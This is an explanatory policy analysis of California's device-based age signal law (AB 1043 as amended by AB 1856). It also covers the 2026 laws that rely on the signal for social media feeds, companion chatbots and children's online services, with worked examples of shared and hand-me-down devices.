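# Device-based age assurance as the standard under California's 2026 child safety laws

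## Age checks online and California's laws of September 2026

Age assurance is any method of establishing an internet user's age or age range, from asking for a birth date to checking a passport. From 1 January 2027, California will require the companies behind operating systems, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, to ask the age of a device's main user and send an age range, called the age signal, to the apps on the device. Several of the state's child safety laws now make this signal an online service's first source for a user's age, including a law on social media and another on companion chatbots, which are AI systems with human-like replies that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over time.

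Governor Gavin Newsom signed those laws on 10 September 2026. The Legislature had created the device check in 2025 with AB 1043, which enacted the Digital Age Assurance Act. (AB stands for a bill that begins in the Assembly, and SB for one that begins in the Senate.) In 2026, before the act's duties had begun, legislators amended it through AB 1856 and wrote it into three further laws. The birth date a parent enters when setting up a phone will therefore help determine whether a 14-year-old gets autoplaying videos and which safeguards a chatbot company switches on.

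Laws that protect minors are weaker online, where companies cannot see their customers. Many of these laws bind a company only if it has "actual knowledge" of a user's age, a legal standard that gives companies little reason to find out. California's 2024 law on social media feeds, SB 976, works this way until the end of 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's tracker of state online safety laws. A developer that receives the age signal cannot claim ignorance, because the law treats it as knowing the user's age range even if it ignores the signal.

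### Declared age, age estimation and age verification

A declared age is one that a user or parent states and nobody checks. A common example is a sign-up form that asks for a birth year, where an 11-year-old can get an account by choosing a year earlier than their own.

Age estimation means guessing a person's age from their face, voice or behaviour, with a margin of error. For example, software might estimate from a selfie that someone opening an account is about 19. The margin matters little for a 40-year-old but a great deal near a legal threshold, because a 15-year-old and a 17-year-old can easily get the same result.

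Age verification confirms a person's age using a document or a trusted record. For example, a customer ordering wine online might upload a photo of their driving licence. It is the most certain of the three methods, but it also requires the most from users, who must have the document and be willing to share it.

California's device check relies on a declared age. The Digital Age Assurance Act requires the operating system's supplier to ask for a birth date, an age or both, but does not require anyone to check the answer. Orrick's entry for the act describes the age as "Self-reported". Official texts are less clear. The bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, is titled "Age verification signals". AB 1709, the new social media law, orders platforms to "verify the age of a user" under the act, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026). AB 2246,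 which covers online services that children are likely to use, tells businesses to "estimate" age with a reasonable level of certainty and refers to the same act for the method. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), a staff analysis for the bill's April hearing, describes the act as establishing "an age verification system". Where a California statute refers to this act, both "verify" and "estimate" mean only obtaining the declared age.

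### Website, app store or device

Who asks for a user's age is a separate choice from how much proof the user must give. If each website or app runs its own check, a 14-year-old with a dozen apps on her phone faces a dozen checks, and a dozen companies hold whatever she submits. This is the oldest arrangement, and it lets each service match the strictness of its check to its own risks.

An app store can instead ask for a user's age once, when she opens her store account, and pass the result to every app she downloads. This covers apps from that store but not websites she opens in a browser. According to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*, Utah, Texas and Louisiana require app stores to verify ages and to block minors from downloading apps without a parent's approval.

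With a device check, the age question comes during the initial setup of a phone's operating system. California chose this approach, but app stores can also relay the age signal, so an app can request it from either the operating system or the store. The account holder, the act's term for an adult user or a minor's parent or guardian, answers the question. The signal describes only the device's primary user, so it suits a teenager's phone far better than a shared family tablet.

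California thus pairs the device with the lightest kind of age assurance, though there is no technical reason the two must go together. A legislature could require an operating system to check a passport, or let an app store accept a typed birth date. Much of the argument over California's system is about either where age is checked or how strictly, not both.

### From the design code to the package of 2026

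California's present laws go back to AB 2273, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which Newsom signed on 15 September 2022. The state's announcement, *Governor Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Bill Protecting Children’s Online Data and Privacy* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2022), presented the act as a privacy measure and credited Assemblymembers Wicks and Cunningham. Wicks also wrote the later device-check bills, AB 1043 and AB 1856. AB 2246 repealed and replaced the design code's original text in 2026.

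SB 976, which followed on 20 September 2024, forbids platforms to knowingly give a minor an addictive feed without a parent's consent. An addictive feed is, roughly, a stream of other users' posts that software selects for a person using information about that person or their device. The law also stops social media notifications to minors during school hours and late at night (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs landmark bill to protect kids from social media addiction*, 2024). From 1 January 2027, a platform must reasonably determine that a user is not a minor, and not knowing the user's age is no longer a defense. Federal courts have blocked some of the law's other provisions.

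On 13 October 2025 Newsom signed AB 1043 along with several other child safety bills. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025) listed "age verification" among the new requirements, another loose use of the term. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap backed the device check and Hollywood studios opposed it, according to GigaLaw's *Calif. Age-Check Bill Supported by Tech Companies Signed Into Law* (2025), which notes that the Utah and Texas laws had split the same companies. The package also included SB 243, the state's first law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Within hours, Newsom vetoed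 a stricter chatbot bill, which would have kept chatbots from everyone under 18 unless the company could ensure that the system would not engage in sexual conversation or encourage self-harm.

The next round of bills met almost no opposition in the Legislature. The Assembly gave final approval to AB 1856 by 69 votes to none on 27 August 2026, and to AB 1709 by 78 to none four days later. An earlier version of SB 1119, the new chatbot law, had passed the Senate by 39 to none.

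Newsom signed the package at a children's museum near San Francisco, ABC News reported in *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Weeks earlier, Meta had settled a lawsuit in which California and 28 other states accused it of designing features to addict children. ABC News put the settlement at up to $18 billion, while the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters put it at $17 billion. Newsom told reporters that parents "can't compete" with the engineers and the algorithms.

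Companies reacted differently to the package. Meta objected to the limits on addictive feeds, arguing that it also uses personalisation to deliver age-appropriate content to teenagers. OpenAI supported the chatbot law, even though legislators had named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had urged Newsom to veto the social media law, arguing that it defined addictive features so broadly that it would amount to a full ban on social media for children under 16.

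### The laws that use the age signal

CalMatters and MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) both report 13 bills in the package. Four concern the age signal. AB 1856 governs the signal itself, and the other three create uses for it.

| Law | Age threshold | Start date | Role of the age signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1856 (amends the Digital Age Assurance Act) | Under 18, in age brackets of under 13, 13 to 15 and 16 to 17; a fourth bracket covers adults | 1 January 2027; 1 July 2027 is the deadline for devices set up earlier | Sets the rules for the signal and makes it the primary indicator of a user's age |
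| AB 1709 (addictive features on social media) | Under 16 | 1 January 2027 | First check before a platform provides an addictive feature; a fallback check applies if the signal is unavailable |
| SB 1119 (companion chatbots) | Under 18 | 1 January 2027; a set of protections for minors is due by 1 July 2027 | The operator uses the signal or applies the protections to all users |
| AB 2246 (online services that children are likely to use) | Under 18 | 1 January 2027 | The business uses the signal to estimate age or gives all users the privacy protections for children |

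A platform needs to know whether a user has turned 16, and a chatbot operator needs to know whether a user has turned 18, so the signal's age brackets divide at those two ages. Neither company needs a birth date, so the signal does not include one.

AB 1709 does not apply to 16- and 17-year-olds, although SB 976 still covers them, and it lets a platform keep a 14-year-old's account open if the platform removes the addictive features. MLex's headline about banning teens therefore overstates the law.

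AB 1709 applies from 1 January 2027, but operating system suppliers have until July to ask people whose devices were already in use for their age. For the first half of the year, many of the phones on which Californians open social media may therefore send no age signal, and platforms will have to rely on the fallback check far more than the statute's order of steps suggests. Chatbot operators and other online services have a simpler option, since they can treat every user as a minor.

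A false age signal is harder to contain than a missing one. If a 12-year-old's device reports that the user is an adult, the social media platform, the chatbot operator and the game maker all receive the same error, and each may act on it unless its own records clearly show a different age. If each company checked age separately, an error in one check would at least not spread to the others.

Other bills in the package do not use the age signal. Until 2031, SB 867 bans toys for children under 16 that contain a companion chatbot. Another bill makes large social media companies liable for up to $1 million per child if their negligence harms children, and a third widens companies' duties to act on child abuse material. The 13 bills do not include two laws on independent auditors for AI companies, which Newsom signed the day before.

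### Four positions on the system

California wants device-based age checks to be the standard. A family gives an age once, every app receives the same age range, and nobody shows a document. Google and Meta have supported that approach. Lawmakers in Utah, Texas and Louisiana want proof of age and a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, because they think a child can get past a question if nobody checks the answer. The European Union offers a common public system that lets people prove they are above a certain age without giving their identity to each website. Opponents of age gates reject all of these approaches because any gate makes adults as well as children state or prove their age before they can read or speak online, and because people who have done no harm bear the cost of compliance. In a letter of May 2026 against AB 1856, EFF (2026) called the Digital Age Assurance Act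 a "censorious regime" and argued that legislators had written it with iOS, Android and Windows in mind, whereas volunteers and small nonprofit teams maintain most open source software. The version that Newsom signed exempts people who distribute an operating system under a licence that lets others copy, share and modify it, which addresses part of that complaint but not the objection to age gates.

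## How a device tells an app the user's age range

The Digital Age Assurance Act's rules are in sections 1798.500 to 1798.504 of California's Civil Code. AB 1856 rewrote all five sections before they took effect, and GovBuddy reprints the final text.

### Setup, download and first launch

Suppose a father buys a phone in January 2027 and sets it up for his 14-year-old daughter. During setup, the operating system must show him a screen that requires her birth date, her age or both. He is the account holder and she is the primary user. The act does not define "primary user", so in practice the father decides who that is. Nobody has to check his answer or confirm that he is her father.

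If the father enters only "14", the operating system cannot tell whether his daughter's next birthday is a week or eleven months away. With her birth date, it can change her bracket on the day she turns 16. The act has no rule for ages entered without a birth date, so a supplier that wants to keep its brackets accurate has good reason to ask for the date.

The operating system may keep the birth date, but it sends only "age bracket data", which the act defines as information that does not identify the person. The daughter's bracket is at least 13 and under 16. The definition lists the four brackets as a minimum, so on its own it would permit narrower ones. But a separate clause limits the operating system to the least information it needs to comply, and the four brackets are enough for that.

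The app store must request the signal from the operating system and give it to any developer who requests it. When the daughter downloads a video app and opens it, the app's developer must also request the signal from the store or the operating system. The request goes through an application programming interface (API), a fixed channel by which one program gets data from another, and the answer comes back in real time. The operating system must supply the signal to a developer who requests it, and the act gives the father and daughter no way to refuse at this stage.

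This duty applies to every app in a store, even a dictionary or a bus timetable. The law is less clear about how often the developer must request the signal. The duty applies when the app "is downloaded onto, and launched from" a device, which could mean the first launch or every launch. The first launch is the better reading because other clauses excuse developers from requesting a signal at every login after a user has created an account, and allow but do not require periodic requests. An app that requested the signal only once, in January 2027, could therefore still treat the daughter as a 15-year-old after she has turned 16.

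The act requires developers to use the age signal to comply with other laws that apply to them, but the signal itself does not block anything. For example, a 14-year-old using a bus timetable app will see the same timetable as everyone else unless another law treats her differently. EFF (2026) wrote that the act makes operating systems and app stores "block young people from lawful speech", but the final text contains no such duty.

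### What the developer is taken to know

Once the video app's developer receives the signal, the act deems the developer to have actual knowledge that the daughter is between 13 and 15. The developer must also treat the signal as the "primary indicator" of her age. If she enters 1999 as her birth year on the app's own sign-up form, the developer should still rely on the signal.

Deemed knowledge also triggers duties under older laws. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis of the final version of AB 1043, cites the California Consumer Privacy Act as an example. Under that law, a business needs a parent's consent to sell or share the personal information of a child under 13, and the child's own consent from 13 to 15, but only if it actually knows the child's age. From 2027 the signal will supply that knowledge, even to companies that none of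 the 2026 child safety laws cover. Legislators chose the signal's age brackets in September 2025 to match the privacy act's age groups, before AB 1709 set its own threshold at 16.

The knowledge also extends beyond the app under two clauses. The first covers any platform of the app, including the developer's website, where the user can create an account for the same service. The second covers any point at which the user creates or logs into an account from the device that sent the signal. Because only the second clause mentions the device, the first appears to apply if the daughter logs into her video account on a school laptop, and the company must then go on treating her as 13 to 15. If she watches videos on the website without logging in, the company has no practical way to connect her with the phone.

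Legislators revised this reach during 2026. The 2025 act applied the knowledge to every platform and point of access, but the spring drafts of AB 1856 limited it to visits from the device itself. The drafts collected by CalMatters (2026) include a middle version from 1 July and the two-clause version from 21 August. The final text is closer to the 2025 act than many summaries suggest, because those summaries describe the spring drafts.

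### When other information overrides the signal

If a developer has "internal clear and convincing information" that a user's age differs from the one in the signal, it must rely on that information instead and may not deliberately ignore it. The act deems the developer to know the age that the information shows. This can require the developer to treat a user as a child when the signal indicates an adult, or the reverse.

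In American courts, "clear and convincing" is a standard of proof above "more likely than not" and below "beyond reasonable doubt". The act does not explain how a company should apply it to its own records. An email in which a mother tells the company that her son is 11 would surely qualify. If the company's software guessed from viewing habits that an apparent adult was about 12, that probably would not qualify, because age estimation has a wide margin of error. Many other cases are less clear, such as a profile that names a middle school. The word "internal" suggests that a developer need not search outside its own records.

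The act gives two examples of information that qualifies, both concerning family accounts. One is age information "shared with a developer or by an account holder" about the user of a subaccount. The "or" looks like an editing mistake. An earlier draft said "a developer or website operator by an account holder", and legislators seem to have left the "or" behind when they removed websites from the bill. Read literally, the phrase covers age information that anyone shares with a developer, including a birth year that a child types into a profile, so a child could override the signal from inside the app. A court would probably read the phrase as the earlier draft had it, since the literal reading would defeat the purpose of the signal.

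### Limits on requesting and sharing the signal

Operating system providers and developers may not share the signal with a third party for a purpose the act does not require. Developers may not request more information than they need to comply. AB 1856 added a rule that nobody may request a signal unless the act or another law requires them to.

That last rule hardly affects app developers, since the act requires all of them to request the signal, but it does affect everyone else. Many apps, for example, contain code from advertising companies. The act does not count a component as an application if nobody offers it to consumers on its own, so the advertising company has no duty to request the signal and therefore no right to request it. The app's developer may not pass the signal on to the advertising company either.

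The act places looser limits on how a developer uses the signal within its own business. It requires the developer to use the signal to comply with the law but does not expressly ban other uses, such as deciding which of the company's own products to promote to teenagers. A court could infer such a ban from the wording, though legislators could easily have written one explicitly.

The act also bars companies from prompting a user to change the age information. This rule is meant to prevent circumvention, according to a Senate committee analysis in the CalMatters database. Without it, a game maker that received a signal for a 12-year-old could show a message suggesting that the player check the phone's age settings.

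Apple, Google and Microsoft make apps as well as operating systems, so the act also includes competition rules. A company that provides an operating system or app store must put at least the same restrictions on its own apps as on other companies' apps. It may not use data it collects from those companies under the act to compete against them.

### Dates, penalties and the good-faith shield

The main duties start on 1 January 2027, with a deadline of 1 July for devices set up earlier. The screen must *require* an answer to the age question during a new setup, but need only *allow* one on these older devices. An owner who ignores the question may leave the device without an age bracket for as long as they keep it. Many devices could therefore still lack a signal well after July, and each law that relies on the signal needs a workable rule for when it is missing.

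Developers of apps that were already on a device must request a signal by the same July deadline. This duty applies only to apps updated on or after 1 January 2026, so a game last updated in 2025 is not covered.

Only the Attorney General can sue under the act. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one, and a court can also order the company to stop. A developer that negligently failed to request signals for 100,000 Californian children could owe up to $250 million. It is unknown how often the state will bring such cases. The Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that if the Attorney General pursued cases, enforcement staff would cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

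A company that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable for a wrong age signal. For example, if the father enters a false birth date and his daughter's phone reports an adult, neither the operating system's supplier nor the video company is liable for the error. The 2025 act gave this protection to operating system suppliers and app stores, and AB 1856 extended it to developers.

EFF argues that the threat of penalties will push operating systems and app stores to verify ages even though the act does not require it. The act's protection for good-faith efforts weakens that argument, because a supplier that asks for the user's age and passes on the answer honestly should be safe from penalties. But courts must judge good faith in light of "available technology". If age estimation becomes cheap and accurate, an Attorney General might argue that asking is no longer enough to show good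 faith. A supplier could reply that the act requires no personal information beyond what its setup question needs. That reply seems stronger under the current text, though a cautious legal department might not want to test it in court.

### How the bill changed between 2025 and 2026

AB 1043 was at first much closer to the laws of Utah and Texas. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Age verification signals* (2025), which analyzes the May 2025 draft, describes a bill that put duties on "covered manufacturers" and required a parent's consent before some users could download apps. On 5 September 2025 the Senate removed the parental controls, cut the number of age brackets and delayed the start to 2027. It also replaced "covered manufacturer" with "operating system provider", according to the California Legislature's *Age verification signals* (2025). The amended bill provided a way to inform companies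 about users' ages, which other laws could then use. Legislative staff hoped that a law that does not dictate how companies design their products would avoid the kind of court challenges brought against the state's earlier child safety laws.

In his signing message, Newsom wrote that streaming services and video game developers believed the system "does not fit their respective products". Many of them already checked ages in their own way, and had to deal with accounts shared by a family and profiles that one person uses on several devices. He urged the Legislature to address these concerns in 2026, before the act took effect.

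The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2026) describes a memo on this problem from the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the Hollywood studios. According to the memo, the 2025 act required developers to rely on their own clear and convincing information when it conflicted with the signal, but did not settle whether they still had actual knowledge of the age in the signal. A streaming company could know from a profile that a viewer was 9 and still be legally treated as knowing, from the tablet's signal, that she was an adult. The MPA wanted apps with family accounts to rely on their own data instead of the signal.

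Wicks chose a rule for all developers rather than an exception for streaming. Under AB 1856, if a developer has better information than the signal, that information replaces the signal as the source of the developer's actual knowledge. A parent's statement about a child's profile counts as better information. The bill also expressly ties the signal to the device's primary user. These changes resolve the contradiction the MPA identified, but streaming companies must still request the signal.

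The MPA also wanted developers to be able to tell app stores not to let minors download their apps, which would spare the developers from processing children's ages. The committee's staff saw some appeal in this for apps with adult-only content, but feared that any company that did not want to comply with child safety laws would shut minors out and families would lose the choice. That is a good reason to reject a general exception, but a weaker reason to reject one limited to adult-only apps. The final act includes neither exception. The MPA was still listed as an opponent in late August.

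The longest dispute was about websites. An early version of AB 1043 covered any "online service, product, or feature", but Wicks narrowed it to apps because of technical and policy complications. AB 1856 brought the phrase back. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that apps reach users through a few organised stores, while websites have no similar channel for passing on a signal. The Assembly committee then designed a channel in which a browser would request the signal from the operating system and relay it to any website that another law required to verify ages.

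Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, supported the extension because children move between apps and websites, and a company could otherwise avoid its duties to a child who used a browser. EFF objected that many more companies would handle information about users' ages. The Senate removed browsers and websites from the bill on 1 July 2026. Two weeks later, EFF withdrew its opposition in *A.B. 1856*, a letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee that called the removal a "critical change" but kept EFF's objections to the underlying act (Alajaji, 2026).

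| Date | Change to the bills |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | AB 1043 covers manufacturers and requires a parent's consent for some downloads |
| 5 September 2025 | AB 1043 loses its parental controls and applies to operating systems and app developers |
| 6 April 2026 | AB 1856 extends the signal to any online service, product or feature |
| 23 April 2026 | Browsers would relay the signal to websites that must verify ages |
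| 18 May 2026 | An exclusion for open-source operating systems appears |
| 1 July 2026 | The Senate removes browsers and websites |
| 21 August 2026 | The Senate settles how far a developer's deemed knowledge extends |

A browser that the daughter downloads from the store is an app, so its developer must request the signal and will know that she is between 13 and 15. But after the removal, the act does not require the browser to tell websites her age range, and its ban on sharing appears to forbid it. Common Sense Media's worry is therefore real. If the video company also has an app, it will still know her age range when she logs into her account on its website. A service that exists only as a website receives no age signal from the device under this act.

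### How far the open-source exclusion reaches

Many different groups publish versions of Linux, the best-known open-source operating system. Some are volunteer groups with no company behind them, and they would have struggled to build and maintain an age interface for California. EFF credited "public outrage" with moving legislators towards an exemption, and CyberInsider (2026) traces AB 1856 itself partly to Linux developers' concerns.

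The exclusion removes from the definition of an operating system provider anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" on terms that let a recipient copy, redistribute and modify the software. It does not name Linux or any particular licence. A volunteer team that publishes a version of Linux on such terms is clearly outside the act's duties for operating systems. A company that sells laptops with the same software probably is too, because the exclusion depends on the licence terms, not on whether anyone makes money.

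Read literally, the clause could reach much further, because it excludes any *person or entity* that distributes an open-source "operating system or application", rather than the product itself. Apple, Google and Microsoft all publish some open-source software, so none of them would count as an operating system provider, and the act would apply to almost nobody. Courts are unlikely to accept that. The sensible reading is that the clause excludes a company only for the software it distributes on open terms, so Microsoft's open-source programs do not exempt Windows.

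Android is a harder example because Google publishes its core as open source, while most phones also include Google software under ordinary commercial terms. Under the sensible reading, the exclusion would cover a volunteer project that builds a phone system from the open core alone, but not the version on a typical phone in a shop, because the buyer has no right to copy and modify the whole system. But the act does not mention such mixtures, and a manufacturer could argue about how much of a system has to be open.

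Makers of open-source apps are not exempt, despite the words "or application", because the exclusion appears only in the definition of an operating system provider, not in those of a developer or an app store. A volunteer who offers a free chess app in a store must request the age signal, as a large company must. A store that distributes other people's apps on a Linux computer must request a signal from the user's operating system provider, but the exclusion means that no such provider exists under the law, so the store and the developers receive no age signal for a child using that computer. The good-faith shield, which takes "reasonable technical limitations" into account, should protect them from penalties.

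### A shared tablet, a streaming profile and a hand-me-down phone

The signal gives the age range of a device's primary user, so it can miss a child who shares the device. Suppose a mother sets up a tablet, names herself as its primary user, and lets her 9-year-old son play on it. Every app receives a signal for an adult, including the games that only the boy opens. The mother has answered truthfully, and the act imposes no liability when someone other than the primary user uses a shared device. She could name the boy as the primary user instead, but then apps would treat her as a child too, unless they had their own convincing information about her age. The Assembly committee's staff expected that a child on a shared device with several subaccounts would not be its primary user, so legislators knew that the signal would often miss such children.

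The act does not clearly provide for separate age signals from each account on a family computer. A mother could create an account for her son and enter his age, and each account could send its own bracket. But the setup screen must ask for the age of the primary user "of that device", which suggests one person per machine, while another clause requires a signal about "a particular user". Sending a separate signal for each account would serve the act's purpose better than reporting the mother's age for everybody, and the act's protection for good-faith efforts makes it unlikely that the Attorney General would penalise a supplier for sending separate signals.

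The streaming example has the clearest answer because legislators wrote AB 1856 with it in mind. On the same tablet, the mother has a streaming account with a profile for her son, and she has told the company that he is 9. The tablet's signal still reports an adult, but the company must go by the profile because a parent's age information about a subaccount overrides the signal (Assembly Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1856 (Wicks)*, 2026). The boy gets a child's protections in the streaming app, even though every other app on the tablet treats him as an adult.

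The same rule has a less welcome effect when the 14-year-old opens the streaming app on her phone and selects her father's profile. The phone's signal gives her age as 13 to 15, but the company has her father's age on that profile and may conclude that an adult is watching. The act does not explain what to do when the signal and the profile are both accurate but describe different people. If the company later learns that the daughter uses her father's profile every evening, that might itself count as clear and convincing information. Until then, the company could reasonably rely on the profile.

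Suppose a mother gives her old phone to her son. If she erases it first, one of them will have to enter an age when setting it up again. If she leaves her account on it, the phone will continue to report an adult. The act does not require suppliers to ask again when a device changes hands. It may even discourage them from asking, since no company may prompt "the user" to change the age information. A yearly message asking whether the phone still has the same main user could break that rule if it appeared to the boy. Emailing the message to the mother would be safer, because the ban covers prompts to the user and she is now the account holder.

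The clause on shared devices fits the hand-me-down phone poorly, because it is no longer shared. The companies would have to rely on the good-faith shield instead, which should protect them. The boy's position is worse than on the family tablet, because his mother may not realise that an answer she gave about herself two years earlier now determines the age range that every app on his phone receives.

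### What Apple and Google offer developers

Apple began building an age interface before California passed AB 1043. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the company argued in a February 2025 white paper that age checks belong in individual apps rather than at the store, and it announced an interface for giving developers age ranges without birth dates. The Declared Age Range API followed later that year in iOS 26, Apple's iPhone software. The API also works on iPads and Macs, according to Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets*. This matters because California's act covers computers as well as phones.

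Apple's interface gives an app the user's age category and indicates how Apple established it. The method is useful where the law requires more than a declared age. In California, sending the method may go beyond what the act permits, because an operating system must send only the minimum information necessary and a developer must treat the signal as the primary indicator of age regardless of the method. Apple could omit the method for Californian users.

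In most places, the user or a parent can decide whether to share the user's age range. Laws in other states have already forced Apple to change this. Apple shares the age range whenever an app requests it for new accounts created in Utah from 6 May 2026 and in Louisiana from 1 July, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. In *Age assurance in Texas*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reported that test users in Texas could still decline to share their age range, although people in some regulated regions could not, according to Apple's documentation. A similar fault in California would leave apps without a signal that the act requires Apple to provide.

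Google's version is the Play Age Signals API, which it still labels a beta. An app requests the user's age range while running, and the default ranges match California's four brackets. The API began returning signals in Brazil on 17 March 2026 and later for Texas users who created their accounts after 28 May, according to Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*.

According to Google's developer guide *Request age signals*, an app first checks whether the law requires sharing for that user. It then requests access, and if the result is "shared", it can retrieve the user's age range. Where sharing is voluntary, adults can choose to share always, never or only after a prompt, while parents decide for children whose accounts they supervise through Family Link, Google's parental control service. California's act doesn't provide a "never" option, so Google will need to treat sharing as mandatory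 there.

Google's terms fill a gap in the act by restricting a developer's own use of the age signal. Google's *Play Age Signals overview* (2025) allows developers to use the information only to provide age-appropriate experiences in compliance with the law. It forbids use for advertising, marketing, user profiling or analytics. A developer that breaks the terms can lose access to the interface or have its apps removed from the store. These restrictions are only contractual. Google can change them at any time, and the Attorney General enforces the act, not Google's contracts.

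The interface is also limited to apps that Google Play updates, but California's act requires an operating system to provide the signal to any covered app store or developer that requests it, and Android users can install apps from other stores. The law firm Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* calls California's model "app-store centric", and Google Play's interface fits that description. But the legal duty rests on Google as the supplier of Android as well as the owner of a store, so Google needs a channel that also works for its competitors' stores.

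Apple and Google have so far introduced mandatory sharing mainly for new accounts. To meet California's July 2027 deadline for existing devices, they will also have to reach people who set up their phones years ago and have no reason to open the settings.

The act's definitions leave another gap on Windows, where many programs come directly from their makers' websites. Microsoft must ask for the primary user's age when someone sets up a new computer, and must make the signal available to stores and developers. Developers must request the signal, but the act defines a developer as someone with an app in a covered store, such as Microsoft's, and a store as a place that distributes apps from third parties. A studio that offers a game only on its own website therefore has no duty to request the signal.

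## Social media: a device check before an addictive feed

Under AB 1709, the age signal affects which features a social media platform may provide. A platform may not provide an addictive feature to a Californian under 16, and it must check the age of anyone, including an adult, before providing one to them. The law names two addictive features, the addictive feed and autoplay, and lets the Attorney General add more by regulation.

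### Which feeds are addictive

Suppose the 14-year-old opens her video app and sees a stream of strangers' clips that software picked because she lingered on similar ones yesterday. This is an addictive feed, which the final text on GovBuddy defines as any service, or part of one, that uses information about the user or her device to select or rank several pieces of user-shared media. Legislators copied the definition almost word for word from SB 976, the 2024 law on feeds.

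If a user switches to a list of the newest posts from people she follows, the feed no longer counts as addictive, because she expressly asked for those people's posts. That exception does not apply if the app reorders the posts by what it predicts she will like, or if videos autoplay. Other exceptions cover private messages, search results (if the app does not keep the search terms attached to her), and the next item in a series by the same creator (if it does not autoplay). A page of the day's most popular videos that is identical for every visitor falls outside the definition without needing an exception.

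A girl under 16 can still follow friends, search and send messages, so EFF overstates the law's effect when it warns of a full ban for under-16s. But an app whose main product is a stream of recommended clips would lose most of what attracts her. Meta objects that it needs personalisation to keep teenagers' content suitable for their age. Another exception partly addresses this by letting a platform select posts using a device signal about whether the user is a minor. Meta could use that signal to hide violent videos from every 14-year-old, but it probably could not use this girl's viewing history to notice that she watches a lot about dieting and show her less of it.

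AB 1709 does not define autoplay, so its coverage of autoplay is less certain than its coverage of addictive feeds. An addictive feed must consist of media that users made or shared, but autoplay has no such limit. A "covered platform" is any website or app that offers an addictive feature as a significant part of its service, so a film streaming service that automatically plays the next episode might qualify. Draft amendments in the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), would have limited the law to social media and services that the Attorney General adds. The final text restored the broader wording and excludes only cloud storage and sites where users only trade or review products. A streaming company could argue that the law covers only "psychologically exploitative" features and that automatically playing the next episode is not one. The Attorney General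 could settle the question by regulation.

### From an account ban to a feature ban

AB 1709 originally would have barred platforms with addictive feeds from letting anyone under 16 keep an account. It was modeled on Australia's ban, which took effect in December 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026) traces the choice of 16 to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that the brain is especially vulnerable during puberty. Committee staff stressed that children could still watch videos without an account, though they would lose what staff called "a community of friends". The Assembly passed this version 76 to 0.

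In the Senate, the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ young people, wrote that online spaces can save the lives of teenagers who have no support at home. ACLU California Action warned that a ban would push teenagers towards less regulated services. The Senate committee's staff added that under-16s would be left with platforms that gave nobody an addictive feed, or with a walled-off children's version if a company chose to build one. Around the time of the hearing on 30 June 2026, Assemblymember Lowenthal, the bill's author, agreed to ban the features instead.

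A study cited in the Assembly committee's analysis offers some support for the change. Among more than 100,000 Australian adolescents, it found that moderate users of social media had the best well-being, while heavy users and those who used none fared worse. The study was observational, so it cannot show that moderate use improves well-being. But if the pattern reflects cause and effect, making the apps less absorbing is a better aim than removing them. Haidt and his colleague Ravi Iyer supported the account ban, arguing that partial limits, such as special accounts for teenagers, work less well and leave each child afraid of missing out. The final law partly addresses that concern by removing the feed for a whole class of 14-year-olds at once, but they still face pressure to be on the app.

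The bill's opening findings still describe "a minimum age requirement for social media use" from an earlier version, though the operative sections no longer contain one. The spring definition of an addictive feature included notifications and endless scrolling. The final definition includes neither, so a list of friends' posts can scroll endlessly.

Legislators also dropped a privacy clause that would have barred platforms from using age-check data for advertising, profiling or recommendations. For social media, it would have closed the gap in how the Digital Age Assurance Act limits a company's own use of the signal.

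### Keeping or deleting the accounts of under-16s

A platform can keep the 14-year-old's account and switch off the addictive features. If it chooses not to admit under-16s on those terms, it must delete their accounts and the associated personal information.

SB 976 makes the first course cheaper than it looks. From January, platforms may not give 16- and 17-year-olds an addictive feed without a parent's consent, so any platform that wants to keep older teenagers needs a version without that feed. Extending it to younger users should cost little more. Large platforms have an interest in keeping future adult customers, so I expect most of them to offer younger users this version.

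Deletion is also harsher when the age signal is wrong. If the mother with the family tablet names her 9-year-old son as its primary user and then logs in to her own social media account on it, the platform may have to treat her as a child. A platform that excludes under-16s would have to delete her account, including her photographs. AB 1709 provides no appeal, and the device law bans prompts, so the platform may not even suggest that she correct the tablet's age setting. A prudent company would check how long she has had the account before deleting it.

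### The fallback check under SB 976

AB 1709 requires a platform to "verify" age under the Digital Age Assurance Act, which means obtaining the user's declared age bracket. A platform that cannot do so must rely on its own age determination under SB 976. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, this sequence spares platforms from checking the same person twice.

The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) explains that, from 1 January 2027, SB 976 allows a platform to provide an addictive feed only if it has actual knowledge or reasonably determines that the user is not a minor, or if it obtains a parent's verifiable consent. AB 1709 has no parental consent option, so a parent can allow the feed for a 16-year-old but not for a 14-year-old.

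The Attorney General must write the rules on what counts as a reasonable determination. The May 2026 draft begins with the device's age signal, which counts as actual knowledge of whether the user is an adult or a minor. If the signal indicates an adult, the platform need not investigate further unless it has clear and convincing information that the user is under 18. If the signal indicates a minor, the platform must withhold the feed or seek consent.

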